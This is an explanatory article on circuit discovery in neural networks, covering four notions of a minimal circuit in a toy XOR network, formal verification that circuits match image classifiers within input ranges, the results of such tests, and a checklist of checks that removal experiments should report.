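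A network could recognise photographs of the same class in different ways. For example, it might recognise minivans from the front by their windscreens and from the side by their wheels. Hamblin and colleagues found a similar case in an AlexNet channel that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, but only because they built a separate circuit from each kind of picture.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan, has a toy network in which several circuits are exactly right. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and its six components are

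v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The network combines its six components with ⊕ ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output is always x₂. Keeping only v₁ gives the same output, and so does keeping only v₂ and v₄, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. These two circuits have no components in common. Of the 64 possible selections of components, 16 reproduce the network's output exactly.

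Removing single components from this network gives misleading results. Without v₂, nothing cancels v₃ and the output becomes x₁ ⊕ x₂, so v₂ looks necessary. But removing v₂ and v₃ together does not harm the output.

Hadad and colleagues use the example to explain four meanings of "minimal". Each applies to a circuit that matches the network.

| Kind of circuit | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
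| quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks the match | all six |
| locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| cardinally minimal | no matching circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

A search that removes components one at a time until it can remove no more guarantees only a locally minimal circuit. In the toy network, it would remove v₆ and then stop, leaving the other five components, although v₁ alone is enough.

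### Proving that a circuit matches its network

A circuit can match its network on every test photograph and still give different outputs on slightly altered copies that look identical. Suppose the network adds max(0, 100(x − 0.5)) to a logit, where *x* is the brightness of one pixel, and the circuit leaves this component out. Their logits match at x = 0.49, where the component is zero, but differ by 2 at x = 0.52.

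Testing more values of *x* might or might not reveal this. A neural network verifier works with the whole range instead. Given that *x* lies between 0.46 and 0.52, it calculates that the component lies between 0 and 2, then carries such limits through the remaining layers. Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and use a verifier to prove that

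|f_G(z) − f_C(z)| ≤ δ

for every picture *z* whose pixels each differ from the photograph's by at most ε. Here f_G and f_C are the correct class's logits in the full network and the circuit, and δ is the largest difference they allow.

They also prove a similar limit for the replacement values. Here the circuit receives the original photograph, while the components outside it may take any values they could have when the network processes a picture within ε of the original.

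The search starts with the full network and tries to remove one component at a time, from the last layer to the first. It removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the limit still holds. Hadad and colleagues compared this with ordinary searches, which check the limit only on the photographs themselves. They used four small networks and built each circuit from three images. The table gives the share of circuits from the ordinary searches that also met the limit over the whole range.

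| Images | Components | Range of inputs | Range of replacement values, zero ablation | Range of replacement values, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| German traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Airport runways | 8 filters | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

Hadad and colleagues report 31 neurons for the digits, but the three layers have 13, 11 and 10, which add up to 34. The runway network predicts a number for steering an aircraft, so they compared its predictions instead of logits.

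The verified circuits pass in every case, since the search requires it. Those with the guarantee for inputs were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones, averaging 19.2 filters instead of 16.5 for CIFAR-10. The percentages leave out tests in which the verifier ran out of time, which were at most 5% of the tests on inputs but 31% of the tests on replacement values for CIFAR-10.

The share of ordinary circuits that pass depends heavily on the settings. For the digits, it fell from 46% to zero as ε rose from 0.005 to 0.05. The criterion for a match mattered just as much, which supports Miller and colleagues' point in an image network:

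| What has to stay the same | Average size of ordinary circuit | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| correct class's logit, within 2 | 12.6 neurons | 19% |
| at least half of the lead over the runner-up | 5.2 neurons | 73% |
| every logit, within 4 | 25.6 neurons | 6% |

The guarantee also covers only near-copies of three images, not other photographs of the same class, and it doesn't establish which concept the circuit detects. A difference of 2 in the logit can change the answer if the lead is small. The CIFAR-10 circuits with guaranteed replacement values had a much stricter limit of 0.1, but they kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they hardly narrow down where in the network recognition happens.

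Requiring both guarantees together can make the search more reliable. In the toy network, adding v₂ to the working circuit v₁ breaks it, so a simple search can get stuck. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks a circuit if the range for replacement values includes the range for inputs and any mixture of activations from that range is itself possible. A single pass of the search then gives a subset-minimal circuit. The second condition is hard to meet because channels in a layer depend on the same pixels. A wheel channel's value on one picture and a window channel's value on another may never occur together.

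Blocking sets help estimate how far such a circuit is from the smallest possible one. A blocking set is a group of components from which every working circuit must include at least one, so finding these sets gives a lower limit on circuit size. For the digits, some circuits from the single-pass search reached that limit, so no smaller circuit could have met the same requirements.

The main obstacle is scale. Finding one CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes with the guarantee for inputs and 90 minutes with the guarantee for replacement values, while the ordinary searches took less than a second. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so in the worst case the time can grow very rapidly with network size. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional channels, 59 times as many as the largest of these networks, and the search would need a separate proof for each channel.

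### What to look for in a removal experiment

Researchers who remove a circuit can guard against most of these problems. The table lists the checks a reader should expect their paper to report, each with a failure it would help to catch.

| What to report | Failure it would help to catch |
|---|---|
| The loss with two replacement values, at least one of them not zero | About nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical GPT-2 component was spoofing |
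| Which photographs the averages or constants came from | A constant taken from minivans preserves the evidence for minivans |
| A control with equal activity or an equally large disturbance | Shuffled changes did as much harm as removing a block of MambaVision |
| Accuracy and false alarms for every class | A network that labels everything "minivan" scores 100% on minivans |
| Whether the experiment removed units or connections | Language-model circuits scored up to 90% by one method and at most 0.5% by the other |
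| Circuits from repeated searches, tested on new photographs | Two circuits for the same class shared only 75 to 89% of their connections |
| The effect of removing parts singly and together | Removing v₂ breaks the toy network, but removing v₂ and v₃ does not |
| Results for different kinds of photograph within a class | One circuit scored well on both addition and boxes by combining two mechanisms |

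Most of these checks only require running the network again on labelled photographs. Repeating the search takes more computation, especially for methods that test every connection. Formal proofs are not yet practical for networks of the size used on ImageNet.
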